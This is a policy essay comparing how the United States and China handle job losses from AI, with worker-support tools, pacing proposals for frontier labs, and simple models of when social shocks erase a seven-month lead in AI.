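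On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise. Their 269-page draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labour unions and consumer groups also objected, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The objections conflicted, so a change that satisfied one group might have alienated another.

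By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, as Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) finds lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but doubts they will do so quickly. After the Democrats' gains in the November elections, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mix of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard has become possible.

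None of these laws pays anyone who loses a job to AI. Late in September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs. Job losses from AI were still small enough for legislators to delay, but they may have less time to act once the losses are large.

### Tools that help people adjust

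Income support is the quickest tool because most democracies already have it. The United States extends unemployment benefits automatically when a state's unemployment rate rises far enough, without a new vote in Congress. But someone who has never had a job usually can't claim them, and recent graduates are the group AI seems to have hurt first. A guaranteed income would cover them. In the largest American trial, reported by Eva Vivalt and colleagues in 2024, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked a little over an hour less per week than a comparison group that received $50 a month. The trial suggests that cash doesn't make most people stop working, but it can't show what would happen if millions lost their jobs at once.

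Wage insurance replaces part of the lost income when someone takes a new job at lower pay. Under an American programme for workers over 50 who had lost their jobs to foreign competition, the government paid half the difference for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000. Someone who went from $45,000 to $35,000 a year would receive $5,000 a year. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just over and just under the age limit, and found that those eligible returned to work sooner and earned more in total. The researchers think the programme paid for itself through higher taxes and lower benefits. A randomised Canadian trial in the 1990s found a smaller benefit, with full-time re-employment rising by about 4 percentage points.

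Wage insurance suits people who value work for more than the pay, but it only helps if there are other jobs to take. Congress let the American programme close to new applicants in 2022. Congress could reopen the programme and extend it to workers displaced by AI within a year or so, though officials would struggle to prove that AI had caused a particular layoff. A programme that covered every displaced worker would avoid that problem but cost more.

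Retraining has a mixed record. A large randomised evaluation of the main American programme found that offering people money for training, on top of help with finding work, had not raised their earnings after 30 months. Programmes that train people for a specific industry, with employers' help, do much better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of four such programmes and found earnings gains of 14 to 39 per cent in the year after training. But these programmes select applicants carefully and most serve people on low pay, so a laid-off lawyer might gain much less. Existing courses can take more students within months, but new ones take years to build up, and AI may be able to do the work before students finish training for it.

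A government can also spread the remaining work among more people. If AI raises output per hour by 25 per cent, employees can produce as much in four days as they did in five, and their employer can pay them the same weekly wage. In a British trial in 2022, 56 of the 61 participating companies kept a four-day week after six months, but they had volunteered and there was no comparison group. Germany subsidises firms that cut hours instead of jobs, and the scheme covered about six million workers in April 2020. A study of Italy's version by Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais found that it saved jobs, but was less useful when a firm's troubles were lasting, because it kept people in jobs with no future. AI is likely to be a lasting shock, so subsidised short hours would mainly give people time to move to other jobs.

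Public stakes in AI companies would give citizens a share of the profits even if they had no work. Alaska does something similar with oil, through a state fund that voters approved in 1976 and that has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the payments left total employment unchanged and slightly increased part-time work. However, dividends from AI would start small. If a public fund owned a tenth of companies making $500 billion a year in profit, each of about 340 million Americans would get roughly $150 a year. A government can buy shares quickly, as the United States did when it took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, but the fund would support people only after AI had become far more profitable.

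Phased deployment slows change by letting AI into sensitive work in stages. California has licensed self-driving cars this way since 2014, first with a safety driver and later without one. In October 2023 it suspended Cruise's permits after an accident, while Cruise's competitor Waymo kept operating. The system contained the damage, but nobody has tested whether phasing AI into office work would prevent unemployment. A regulator that already issues licences could start phased deployment within months.

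### Does rivalry leave time for this?

Abiri coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race. On this "win first, tidy up later" view, every month gained matters more to national security than any risk that oversight could reduce. Senator Ted Cruz used the argument in 2025 to oppose "European-style regulations", and AI companies used it to ask for lighter rules. Abiri finds a milder version in Beijing, which dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its 2023 rules for generative AI.

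Abiri argues that this belief depends on three assumptions: that a lead will last, that rules slow innovation, and that a faster country is safer. The evidence on the first is mixed, since rivals copy each invention within a year but the American lead has persisted. Against the second, Abiri argues that clear rules attract investment by reducing uncertainty, and credits environmental standards with helping to create electric-car makers such as Tesla and BYD. Good rules can do this, but the EU told companies to prepare for duties before anyone had finished writing the technical details. Against the third, Abiri points out that without safeguards AI could help a country's enemies spread disinformation or make biological weapons.

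Critics of delay usually reply that it would let a rival without those scruples take the lead. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Even Amodei opposes letting authoritarian states get ahead.

This reply has some force against rules that slow the development or use of AI, but much less against the other tools. Wage insurance and courses for electricians don't delay training runs. Paying a million displaced workers $5,000 a year would cost $5 billion, about half of one per cent of American defence spending. Such programmes might also speed up adoption by giving people less reason to resist it. Income support for tens of millions would cost much more, but a country would need it only if AI had already replaced a great deal of human work, in which case output should have risen too.

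### What slowing down costs

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The next day, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, used its forecasting model to estimate that the delay would push back dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers continue other work during the six weeks. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher than the model's estimate.

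A delay of two to three days is about 1 per cent of a seven-month lead. The United States lost even less than that, because other American companies didn't stop. Investors didn't seem to mind either, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. But the delay did little harm because it changed so little, so it is poor evidence that a longer one would do little harm too.

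Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates how far each would delay two milestones if companies applied it to every improvement in their models:

| Waiting period | AI that can fully automate AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
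| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

The delay can be longer than the waiting period because each new model has to wait in turn. It isn't much longer, since researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result isn't independent confirmation of Lifland's. Lifland describes the uncertainty as high, and that model forecasts systems that nobody has built.

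If only American companies had to wait, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up 50 to 70 per cent of a seven-month lead. The loss would be smaller if Chinese companies depend on imitating American models, because they would then slow down too. It would be larger if a few months mattered more by then than they do now.

A waiting period also works only if companies obey it. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic didn't delay its public share sale despite Amodei's worries, and argues that outside monitors need government penalties behind them, as banking regulators have. A law creating such penalties would have to pass the same veto points that stopped the June draft.

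Lifland believes that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an agreement with China. If China refused, American companies would resume research, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

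Helping workers may require less time than making superintelligence safe. Even a four-month delay would give Congress time to raise unemployment benefits, if it acted as quickly as it did in 2020. Designing a new training system or a public investment fund would take longer, so a government that wants those in place before large job losses would have to start before it can be sure the losses will come.

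## How China manages disruption, and where it is fragile

China issued a national policy on job losses from AI before the US Congress had passed any law to help the workers affected. On 23 October 2026 the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments to introduce AI first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous, and to be cautious in industries that employ a lot of people. In fields that companies need permission to enter, officials reviewing an AI project that could destroy many jobs must now assess that risk. ifeng's *国务院办公厅发文：减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026) reproduces the text.

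China's one-party state slows automation in some trades and speeds it up in others, presses companies to keep workers, deletes complaints and breaks up protests. The evidence on how well these measures manage disruption from AI is very uneven.

### Choosing where AI goes first

In The Ideas Letter, Jeremy Shapiro calls China's approach "state-managed sequencing". The government pushes automation where the country is running out of workers and holds it back where it would put many people out of work at once.

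According to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), China installs 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots each year and already has about 2 million. Meanwhile, its population aged 16 to 59 fell by nearly 7 million in 2024. If three quarters of those people would have worked, China lost about 5 million workers, equal to 0.7 per cent of its 734 million jobs. AI could remove a similar share of jobs every year without adding to unemployment if displaced workers could fill the jobs that retirees leave. Often they can't, because many retirees are farmers and factory workers, while AI threatens translators and programmers. China has also been raising its retirement ages since 2025, which keeps older people in work for longer. Guojun He, an economist at the University of Hong Kong, expects automation to partly offset the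 economic effect of a shrinking workforce.

Officials also distinguish between kinds of driver. According to *(Robots) serve the people* (2026), an article in The Economist, the company Neolix runs about 1,200 driverless delivery vans in the city of Qingdao, and senior officials in the surrounding province want as many as 15,000 such vehicles by the end of 2027. The vans carry goods between businesses, such as meat from markets to restaurants. Many people who do this work are in their sixties, and few young people want to replace them.

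The government is more careful with taxis and home deliveries. Online platforms have about 22 million drivers and couriers, many of them rural migrants or people who have lost other work. China had seven million registered ride-hailing drivers in 2024, up from 4.4 million two years earlier, and The Star's *Robotaxis are picking up pace* (2024) described driving as a last resort in a slow economy. So these jobs partly serve as unemployment insurance. Drivers are also good at organising. After they went on strike and protested in Wuhan in 2024, city officials told Baidu, which runs robotaxis there, to stop publicising its figures.

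The pause in 2026 had a different cause. In March, dozens of Baidu's robotaxis suddenly stopped in Wuhan and stranded their passengers. The government then suspended new permits, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Even so, Caixin Global's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026) reported that two of Baidu's competitors had added hundreds of driverless cars that year by late May. Regulators later resumed issuing permits in some cities, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*. By the end of October, companies were expanding their fleets faster, according to Caixin's *自动驾驶如何走出“试验田”* (2026).

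Shapiro believes China has postponed robotaxis partly to protect drivers. The events of 2024 support this, but the permit freeze followed a safety failure and was temporary. The government doesn't publish its deliberations, so outsiders can't tell how much concern about jobs contributed to the delay.

Officials' caution about robotaxis has causes beyond the number of drivers at risk. The bank Goldman Sachs expects more than 700,000 robotaxis within five years. If each replaced two drivers, about 280,000 drivers a year would lose their work. Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026) reports that the government plans to help 25 million unemployed urban workers find new jobs between 2026 and 2030. That is 5 million a year, so robotaxis would add less than 6 per cent. Officials probably watch drivers closely because drivers can stop traffic,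 and because people who lose other jobs count on driving for work.

Office workers get much less protection. Chan and Fu (2026), in *Workers in China worry over being replaced*, describe a Beijing programmer who lost his job along with about 160 colleagues, two weeks after his boss asked him whether AI could soon replace people in coding. A translator in Chengdu told them that pay in the industry had fallen by more than half. According to IDC, a market research firm they cite, the share of Chinese industrial companies using AI models and agents rose from 9.6 per cent in 2024 to 47.5 per cent in 2025, though some of those companies may be counting small trials. Through its AI Plus plan, the government is pressing companies to adopt AI quickly, but it is also asking them to keep their workers. A company that can't do both has to guess which matters more to the government.

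### Keeping workers in their jobs

Chinese courts have made it more expensive to replace a worker with AI. In 2022 a technology company in Hangzhou hired a man named Zhou at 25,000 yuan (about $3,600) a month to check the output of AI models, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). When AI took over his job, Zhou refused a demotion and the company dismissed him. The city's intermediate court ruled the dismissal illegal because the company was neither downsizing nor in difficulty, according to Fortune (2026). *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings* (Jungco, 2026) puts the compensation at more than 260,000 yuan.

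That is about ten months of Zhou's salary. If the AI cost nothing to run, his employer would recover that sum within a year, so many employers would still replace him. PC Gamer's *No, China hasn't made it illegal to fire humans* explains that companies can still replace people with AI, but AI alone isn't a lawful reason for dismissing them. A Beijing labour authority had published a similar decision the previous December, about a man who collected map data. But lower courts in China don't set binding precedents, and the rulings give little help to couriers without employment contracts. China has also published far fewer court judgments since 2021, so it is hard to know whether these cases are typical.

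On this point the October policy is weaker than the rulings. The government only encourages companies to try a "buffer period", in which they would warn affected workers before using AI on a large scale and help them change jobs. It has stronger tools. It refunds part of the unemployment insurance contributions of firms that lay off few people, and it can tell state-owned companies to hire more graduates. But a company that keeps workers it doesn't need gains less from AI, so protecting jobs this way reduces the productivity gains China wants from adopting it.

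### Young people and the safety net

China's urban unemployment rate was 5.1 per cent in October 2026, below the government's target of about 5.5 per cent, but it varied widely by age. TMTPost's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026) gives 17.2 per cent for people aged 16 to 24, 7.3 per cent for those aged 25 to 29, and 3.9 per cent for those aged 30 to 59. *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (Cheng, 2026) reported that the youngest group's rate had reached a record in August. Most of this youth unemployment can't be due to AI, because the rate was already high before companies used AI much.

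August's rate was a record only under the current method. In June 2023 the youth rate reached 21.3 per cent, and the government stopped publishing it. When publication resumed in January 2024, the rate no longer included students. There are good reasons to exclude them, but the five-month gap came when the figures were most embarrassing. Like most countries, China also treats anyone who worked for an hour in the survey week as employed, so a dismissed programmer who now drives a taxi isn't counted as unemployed. People who go back to their villages drop out of the urban figures. In the winter of 2008–09, the government estimated that about 20 million migrant workers had lost their jobs and gone home, but the official urban unemployment rate hardly changed.

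Unemployment insurance reaches few of the people who need it. At the end of 2023, about 244 million people belonged to the scheme, roughly half of China's 470 million urban workers, but only about 3.5 million were receiving benefits. An urban unemployment rate of 5.1 per cent implies that about 25 million people were out of work, so only about one in seven received benefits. Claimants must usually have paid in for a year and lost their job against their will, which excludes graduates who have never worked. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reports that the October policy promises full and timely benefits, but only to eligible people. It also quotes Cai Fang, a leading Chinese labour economist, as saying that the government should prepare institutions before AI's impact arrives.

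Thin welfare also makes it harder to create new jobs. People who can't count on benefits save more in case they lose their jobs, and Chan and Fu link this fear of unemployment to China's weak consumer spending. If people spend less, shops and restaurants have fewer jobs for workers displaced by AI.

### How repression can help innovation

China's government can also stop discontented people from organising. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors often left criticism of the government online but removed posts that might bring people onto the streets. Nobody outside the government can count the protests that still take place. The police ministry reported 87,000 public disturbances in 2005 and then stopped publishing the figure. China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong group that tracked strikes, closed in June 2025.

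Repression may even contribute to China's technical progress. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on facial recognition, which police use to identify people in camera footage. They combined data on unrest from news reports with government purchasing contracts and records of the software that AI firms had registered with the industry ministry. The data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million contracts between 2013 and 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

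The researchers found that local police bought more facial recognition software and high-resolution cameras in the three months after unrest. Police forces that had bought more of the software later hired fewer officers. Places with unrest might have been about to buy the technology anyway, so the researchers also looked at unrest that the weather helped to cause, much as Caprettini and Voth used soil in their study of the Swing riots. They found similar purchases after that unrest.

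When the weather favoured protest, unrest rose less in places whose police had already bought more facial recognition. AI that other government departments had bought made no such difference, which suggests that the effect came from policing rather than from general wealth or technical skill.

Two years after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about 10 more software products than the 20 or so it would have produced without the contract, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Some of the extra products were for commercial customers, and the firms became three times as likely to start exporting. Firms without contracts didn't seem to suffer. Police contracts bring in money, and they may also give a company access to government data that it can use to train commercial software. Unrest leads to police contracts, which help firms improve their technology, and better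 technology helps the government suppress unrest.

Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry rests mainly on repression. Most of the new products were small improvements. The study depends on news reports, so if police with better technology are also better at keeping protests out of the news, the study will overstate how much unrest they prevented. Facial recognition may be a special case, because police cameras produce the data it needs, but their footage is much less useful for training a language model that writes software.

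The weather test is also a limited guide to AI and jobs, because good weather gives people who are already angry an opportunity to protest, whereas mass layoffs would make more people angry. Surveillance that helps contain protests on days with good weather might fail to contain them after mass layoffs.

### What China's leaders may not see

In the 2022 Foreign Affairs essay *Spirals of Delusion*, the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI could make dictators' mistakes worse. Democratic leaders learn about their failures from elections, courts and the press. Autocrats have fewer such sources. Cameras can show them who came to a protest, but not what people at home think. Citizens hide their opinions, and officials report what their superiors want to hear. An AI system trained on this information will reproduce its errors, and a ruler may trust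 the result more because it comes from a machine. Policies based on that result then produce more misleading data.

Suppose that 1,000 dismissed workers in a city are angry, and 100 of them complain online. Censors delete the posts but can still read and count them. The next year the same 1,000 people are just as angry, but fear has reduced the number of complaints to 50. Because complaints have halved, the government may conclude that its policy is working.

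Eddie Yang, another political scientist, later tested part of this argument using censorship data from China. He found that AI got worse at recognising politically sensitive posts when repression had left fewer of them to learn from, and that more data of the same kind didn't easily solve the problem. Material from freer countries did help, so China can partly make up for its own censorship by training AI on foreign text. But Yang tested a tool for censors, and his findings fall well short of showing that AI misleads China's leaders.

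There is more evidence that officials mislead China's leaders without help from AI. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness, and the government locked down the city nearly three weeks later. Officials also distort economic statistics. Wei Chen, Xilu Chen, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song estimated in 2019 that China had overstated its growth by nearly 2 percentage points a year for much of the period after 2008, largely because local governments had an incentive to exaggerate. A mayor who has to meet an employment target has the same incentive to understate job losses from AI.

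The central government still has ways to learn about local problems. It runs the unemployment survey itself instead of relying on local officials, and cities run complaint hotlines. The political scientist Peter Lorentzen has argued that China tolerates small protests partly because Beijing learns from them which local governments are failing. Graduates who give up looking for work and move back in with their parents are much easier to overlook than people who protest, such as Wuhan's taxi drivers.

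### Layoffs in a growing economy

China has survived one very large employment shock. Between 1998 and 2003, state-owned companies laid off about 28 million workers. In 2002, thousands of them marched in the industrial city of Liaoyang over unpaid wages and corruption. The authorities paid some of what they owed and imprisoned two of the leaders, and the protests never became a national movement. The government kept political control through those layoffs, so it might also get through a wave of job losses from AI.

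Conditions were more favourable then. The economy was growing by 8 to 10 per cent a year, private companies and exporters were hiring, and many city workers had just bought their flats from their employers at a discount. In 2026 growth is slower, and a long property slump has reduced families' wealth. If AI causes the layoffs, it may also be able to do many of the new jobs that laid-off workers would once have moved into. People who accept one-party rule because they get richer each year have less reason to accept it when they stop getting richer, and the party can't offer them a change of government instead.

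### China and the United States compared

Four questions bring out the main differences between the two systems.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| How fast does the government notice harm? | The press and researchers can publish bad news, but gradual losses are hard to see | It monitors citizens closely, but they and local officials have reasons to hide bad news |
| How fast does policy change? | Usually slowly, unless the harm is sudden and obvious | Quickly once the leaders agree, but not at all while they refuse |
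| Who bears the loss? | Displaced workers, though they can vote for more help | Mostly migrants, couriers and young people, who can't |
| What happens after a failure? | Voters can replace the government, and policy may swing | The same leaders reverse the policy or persist with it |

China's speed isn't always an advantage. In July 2021 it banned for-profit tutoring of schoolchildren in core subjects. The industry collapsed within months, and New Oriental, one of the largest firms, dismissed 60,000 people. Many tutors were recent graduates, so the government added to the youth unemployment it now has to deal with. China can also be very slow. It kept its one-child policy until 2015, more than 20 years after the birth rate had fallen below the level needed to keep the population stable, which is one reason workers are now scarce. The October policy on AI wasn't especially fast either. The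 labour ministry had promised it months earlier, and the South China Morning Post described it in advance as the central government's first systematic response to the problem.

The United States protects workers from losses only moderately better than China does. Its regular unemployment benefits reach a little over a quarter of the unemployed, about twice China's share. American workers have more ways to demand help, including independent unions and elections, but Congress can take a long time to respond, as the previous section showed.

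China and the United States differ most in what happens after a failure. China kept its strict Covid-19 controls for most of 2022, then dropped them within weeks, after protests and outbreaks it couldn't contain. Many old people still lacked enough vaccine doses, and several studies estimate that more than a million people died in the wave that followed. The same leaders stayed in power. American governments also made serious mistakes in the pandemic, but voters removed the president in November 2020. A new government has less reason to defend the old policy, though its own policy isn't always better.

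### Which country is better placed

The United States currently looks better placed than China, because its lead in AI outweighs its less stable politics. Americans' disputes over AI have delayed some data centres, but the country still has far more computing power than China. The Chinese government has kept order through political control, but it hasn't closed the gap in AI models or found work for enough young people. This judgement assumes that a lead of several months is worth having and that the American government keeps functioning despite its disputes.

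The judgement would be wrong if wide use of AI mattered much more than model quality and China were well ahead in use. Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, think China may be years ahead in using AI and in public trust. They point to its 18 fully automated port terminals and the 260 hospitals that have adopted DeepSeek. The ports are strong evidence, but Ding suspects that some hospitals adopted DeepSeek for publicity, and he expects the United States to lead in adoption. Klaassen and McDonald don't want democracies to copy China's methods. They think worker protections and outside safety tests would win enough trust for people to accept AI willingly.

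China might also cope better at first if job losses came suddenly. For the first year or two, its government would probably keep order better than the US government, because it can halt a technology by order and prevent protests from spreading, while most US laws need 60 votes in the Senate. Over ten years, Americans would have several chances to elect a government that offered more help, while China would depend on its leaders recognising the problem and on enough growth to pay for a solution. This forecast is less certain for China than for the United States, because the Chinese government doesn't publish figures on strikes and protests that would show the current level of discontent.

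## How large a social shock would cancel a lead

A large enough social shock in the United States, but not in China, would cancel the advantage the United States gets from its AI lead. Nobody has measured how large the shock would have to be, but a few simple models narrow the range.

### A long race for net benefits

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, directly compares the benefits of a lead in AI with the costs of disruption. The pentathlon consists of five contests: developing AGI, adopting AI across the economy, dominating the world market for it, using it in the armed forces, and avoiding a disaster caused by careless competition. Jackson, a researcher at RAND, thinks too many governments focus on building advanced AI first and overlook the longer competition that follows. The benefits and costs then arrive year by year, and the country that accumulates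 the largest net benefit wins.

Based on an argument by the sociologist Charles Perrow, Jackson expects the costs to persist. In complex systems such as power plants, small failures combine in ways no designer foresaw. If the parts are closely linked and events move fast, operators can't stop the damage from spreading. Perrow called these failures "normal accidents" because safety devices never eliminate them. Companies are now connecting AI agents, which act quickly and sometimes unpredictably, to such systems.

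Jackson describes four futures in which AI brings large benefits but its costs differ.

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Large net benefit | Most accidents are small and local, and few workers lose their jobs |
| 2. Small net benefit | Accidents are larger or more frequent, and job losses may cause substantial unrest |
| 3. Small net cost | Large-scale damage is frequent, labour unrest may be widespread, and accidents spread between firms and countries |
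| 4. Large net cost | Damage is close to catastrophic, with widespread violence and worldwide misuse of AI |

In Jackson's main example, the runner-up gets the same yearly benefits as the winner, only later, and its costs are 5 per cent lower. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and costs the winner 95, leaving a net benefit of 5. The runner-up's costs are 90.25, leaving 9.75. If the winner starts four years earlier, it has accumulated a net benefit of 20 when the runner-up begins. The runner-up then closes the gap by 4.75 a year and catches up about 8.2 years after the winner started.

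If the winner's costs are only 10, it nets 90 a year and the runner-up nets 90.5. The winner has accumulated 360 when the runner-up begins, and the gap closes by only 0.5 a year, so the runner-up catches up 724 years after the winner began.

The same calculation for other invented costs shows how long it takes the runner-up to draw level, counting from the winner's start:

| Winner's yearly costs, out of benefits of 100 | With a four-year head start | With a seven-month head start |
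|---|---|---|
| 10 | 724 years | 106 years |
| 50 | 84 years | 12 years |
| 80 | 24 years | 3.5 years |
| 90 | 13 years | 1.9 years |
| 95 | 8.2 years | 1.2 years |

If the leader has a four-year head start, a runner-up with slightly lower costs can catch up within a decade only if costs are close to benefits. When costs are 10, even a runner-up with no costs would need 40 years to catch up. A seven-month head start, about the size of the American lead in AI models, is much easier to overcome.

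Costs nearly as large as AI's benefits would be enormous. Jackson cites the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed Windows computers around the world in 2024 and cost American firms more than $5 billion. If AI raised America's annual output of roughly $30 trillion by a tenth, costs of 95 per cent of that gain would equal about 570 such failures a year. Accidents in the past few years have cost far less than this, so the costs would have to come from deliberate attacks, social disruption or much worse accidents.

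### How easily the result changes

Jackson's example gives both countries the same benefits. If the leader's better models raised its benefits from 100 to 105, it would net 10 a year with costs of 95. A runner-up with 5 per cent lower costs would net 9.75 and never catch up. A 5 per cent advantage in costs is therefore worth slightly less than a 5 per cent advantage in benefits, even when costs are very high.

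The example also keeps costs constant. Suppose instead that they start at 95 and fall by 10 per cent a year in both countries as people learn to use AI safely. The winner gains about 73 in the four years before the runner-up joins it. The runner-up's savings shrink as costs fall and total at most about 31, so it never catches up. But costs might rise as AI becomes more capable, which would help the runner-up.

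The winner's accidents may also cross borders before the runner-up has any benefits to offset them, as Jackson acknowledges. If the runner-up bore costs equal to a tenth of the winner's during the four-year head start, it would start at minus 38 and take about 16 years to catch up instead of 8. Spending more to get there first has the opposite effect, because it reduces the winner's lead. If the winner had spent 20 more than its rival, its net benefits over those four years would only offset the difference.

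Jackson deliberately ignores how benefits and costs are distributed within a country, but this distribution matters most for social stability. In a country of 100 people, for example, AI might bring benefits of 100 and costs of 10. If ten people receive all the benefits and the other 90 bear the costs, the country has a net benefit of 90, but nine people in ten are worse off. They may well vote to restrict AI, which would reduce the benefits. The country could drop from the first scenario to the second without AI becoming more dangerous.

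Jackson therefore regards help for displaced workers as both social policy and part of the competition between countries. Other measures include limiting how many actions an AI agent can take in an hour and keeping a way to run power grids without AI. Few of these measures slow research on models, so a leader could adopt them too, and a runner-up can't count on keeping a cost advantage.

### When the leader stops growing

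Jackson's model adds up net benefits but doesn't reinvest them. In Forethought's growth equation, output feeds its own growth, but this doesn't protect a leader from a long social shock.

Suppose again that the strength of the feedback, k, is 0.02 and that the leader starts with an output of 1. By year 20 its output is 1.67. A social crisis then stops its growth completely, while a rival that started at 0.9 keeps growing. The rival draws level when

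0.9 / (1 − 0.018t) = 1.67

which gives a t of about 25.6. The lead is gone 5.6 years after the crisis began. If the rival started at 0.5, it doesn't draw level until year 70, so the leader could stagnate for 50 years before losing its lead.

Each rival follows the leader's path with a fixed delay, of 5.6 years in one case and 50 in the other. If the leader's growth stalls completely, its lead is gone once the stall has lasted as long as the delay, however fast the economies are growing. The leader's output is 19 per cent above the closer rival's at year 20 and would be 56 per cent above it by year 40, but the rival would still catch up in 5.6 years if the stall began in year 40. Even a self-reinforcing lead, of the kind Sytsma models, lasts only while the leader keeps growing.

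Most social shocks would slow a country's AI progress without stopping it. The time a lead would then last equals its original length divided by the fraction of its speed that the leader loses. If a backlash made American AI progress 10 per cent slower and China kept its pace, a seven-month lead would last nearly six years. If the backlash halved American progress, the lead would last 14 months.

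Economic stalls lasting several years are rare in rich countries, but the United States had one after 1929. Its output fell by about a quarter and didn't regain its earlier level until 1936. The United States was still by far the largest economy afterwards, because no rival had been close behind it.

The calculation ignores copying, shocks that hit both countries, and war. A rival that relies on imitation would slow down once it had copied everything the stalled leader had. If AI disrupts both societies, and the leader stalls for three years while the rival stalls for two, the leader loses only one year of its lead. War could destroy either country's output, and a leader that saw its advantage disappearing might be tempted to use force while it still could.

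### What seven months are worth

If China gets the same economic benefits from AI seven months after the United States, the American lead is worth roughly seven months of AI's contribution to growth. If AI adds 1 percentage point a year to growth, that is about 0.6 per cent of output. A shock that reduced American output by 0.6 per cent more than Chinese output would cancel the gain. If AI adds 10 percentage points a year, the difference would have to be between 5 and 6 per cent.

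Past shocks fall on both sides of these thresholds. The most serious episodes of unrest reduced output by around 1 per cent, while populist governments left it about 10 per cent lower after 15 years. If AI raises growth only modestly, serious unrest could cancel the economic value of a seven-month lead for a time. If AI raises growth by 10 percentage points a year, the shock would have to be closer in size to the damage done by populist governments, which builds up slowly. These thresholds cover only economic value. A seven-month lead in hacking, for example, could matter far more than its effect on output.

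*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares a "Tool World", where AI assists people, with an "Agent World", where AI works autonomously. Sytsma estimates that economies in which agents make up at least 90 per cent of the research workforce gain a growth advantage of 25 percentage points or more by 2045. On these estimates, giving up autonomous AI until then would be justified only if it brought other benefits, such as safety, stability or a fairer distribution, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on how averse to risk the country is.

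The loss from an average populist backlash comes close to the bottom of that range. If the loss grew evenly to 10 per cent of output over 15 years and then stayed there, it would total 1.25 times a year's output after 20 years, ignoring growth and interest. Avoiding that loss could justify giving up autonomous AI only if Sytsma's lowest estimate were right, agents were certain to cause such a backlash, and tools were certain not to.

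### Measuring a country's net resources

In *The Power of Nations*, the political scientist Michael Beckley applies a similar idea to national power as a whole. He calculates a country's net resources by subtracting the costs of welfare and security, including domestic policing, from what it produces. Scholars usually compare countries by gross measures, such as GDP or an index that gives weight to population and steel production. Beckley objects that these measures don't deduct those costs, which may leave a poor country with a huge population little for competing abroad.

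Few countries have reliable records of these costs going back two centuries, so Beckley uses a shortcut:

net resources ≈ GDP × GDP per head

Suppose one country has 100 people and an output of 100, and another has 20 people and an output of 60. The first has the larger economy, but its output per head is 1, against 3 for the second. Multiplying output by output per head gives the first country a score of 100 and the second a score of 180.

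Beckley cites Britain's defeats of China in the nineteenth-century Opium Wars as evidence. China had a much larger economy when the wars began, but most of its output went on keeping its population alive. Beckley also tested the measures on data from wars and disputes, and found that the shortcut identified the winners more often than gross measures did. This supports the shortcut, but it doesn't prove that welfare and security costs explain the result, because countries with high output per head also tend to have better weapons and better-trained soldiers.

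For the United States and China, the result depends heavily on how one converts their currencies. At market exchange rates, American output is $30 trillion and Chinese output is about $19 trillion, so the United States scores about ten times as high. Adjusting for China's lower prices raises Chinese output to about $41 trillion, which makes the American score only a little over twice as high.

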